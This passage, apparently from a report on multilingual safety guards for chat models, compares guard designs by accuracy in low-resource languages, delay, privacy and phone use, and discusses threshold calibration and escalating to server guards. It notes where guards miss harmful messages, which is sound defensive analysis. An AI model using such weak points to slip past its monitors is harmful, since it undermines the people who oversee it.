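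These numbers understate the labelling a guard needs, because harmful messages are rare. If one message in 100 is harmful, annotators would have to read about 10,000 random messages to find 100 harmful ones. Labelling only the messages the guard flags would be quicker, but this would leave out the harmful ones it misses and make the threshold too high. Examples from a public test may also differ from real traffic. When Vangala and Vangala set thresholds on one published part of the tweet data and checked them on another, the result for Moroccan Arabic fell to 80%, below the 90% target.

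### Comparing the designs

| Design | Accuracy in low-resource languages | Added delay | Privacy | Use on a phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate first | From fairly good to no better than flagging everything | High, because the translator writes out the whole message | An outside translation service would see the messages | Hard, because it needs a second model |
| Reuse the chat model's representations | Good with a 70B chat model, probably with more false alarms | Almost none | No one else sees the messages | Only if the chat model runs there too |
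| Send to a larger guard | Usually better, but can still be poor | From unnoticeable to most of a second per check | Messages leave the phone | Needs a connection |
| Separate thresholds | Trades missed harm for false alarms | Almost none | Annotators must read some real messages | Yes |

For a company that runs a large open chat model on its own servers, reusing the model's representations looks like the best value. It needs only a tiny extra network and adds no delay for users. On a phone, the chat model would be much smaller, and Verma and colleagues didn't test whether languages align as well in a small text model.

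A translator and a guard might fit on a phone together if both were small. X-Guard's translator has about 0.7 billion parameters, and *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) describes LeanGuard, a 0.4-billion-parameter guard released in a format for use on devices. Together they would have about 1.1 billion parameters, but the translator was X-Guard's weak point.

The most practical arrangement for a phone is probably a small guard with separate thresholds that sends messages to a larger guard on a server when its confidence is low or it handles the language badly. This creates a different inequality, because English speakers could keep nearly all their messages on the phone and use the guard offline, while Burmese speakers would have to send most of theirs to a company's server to get similar protection.
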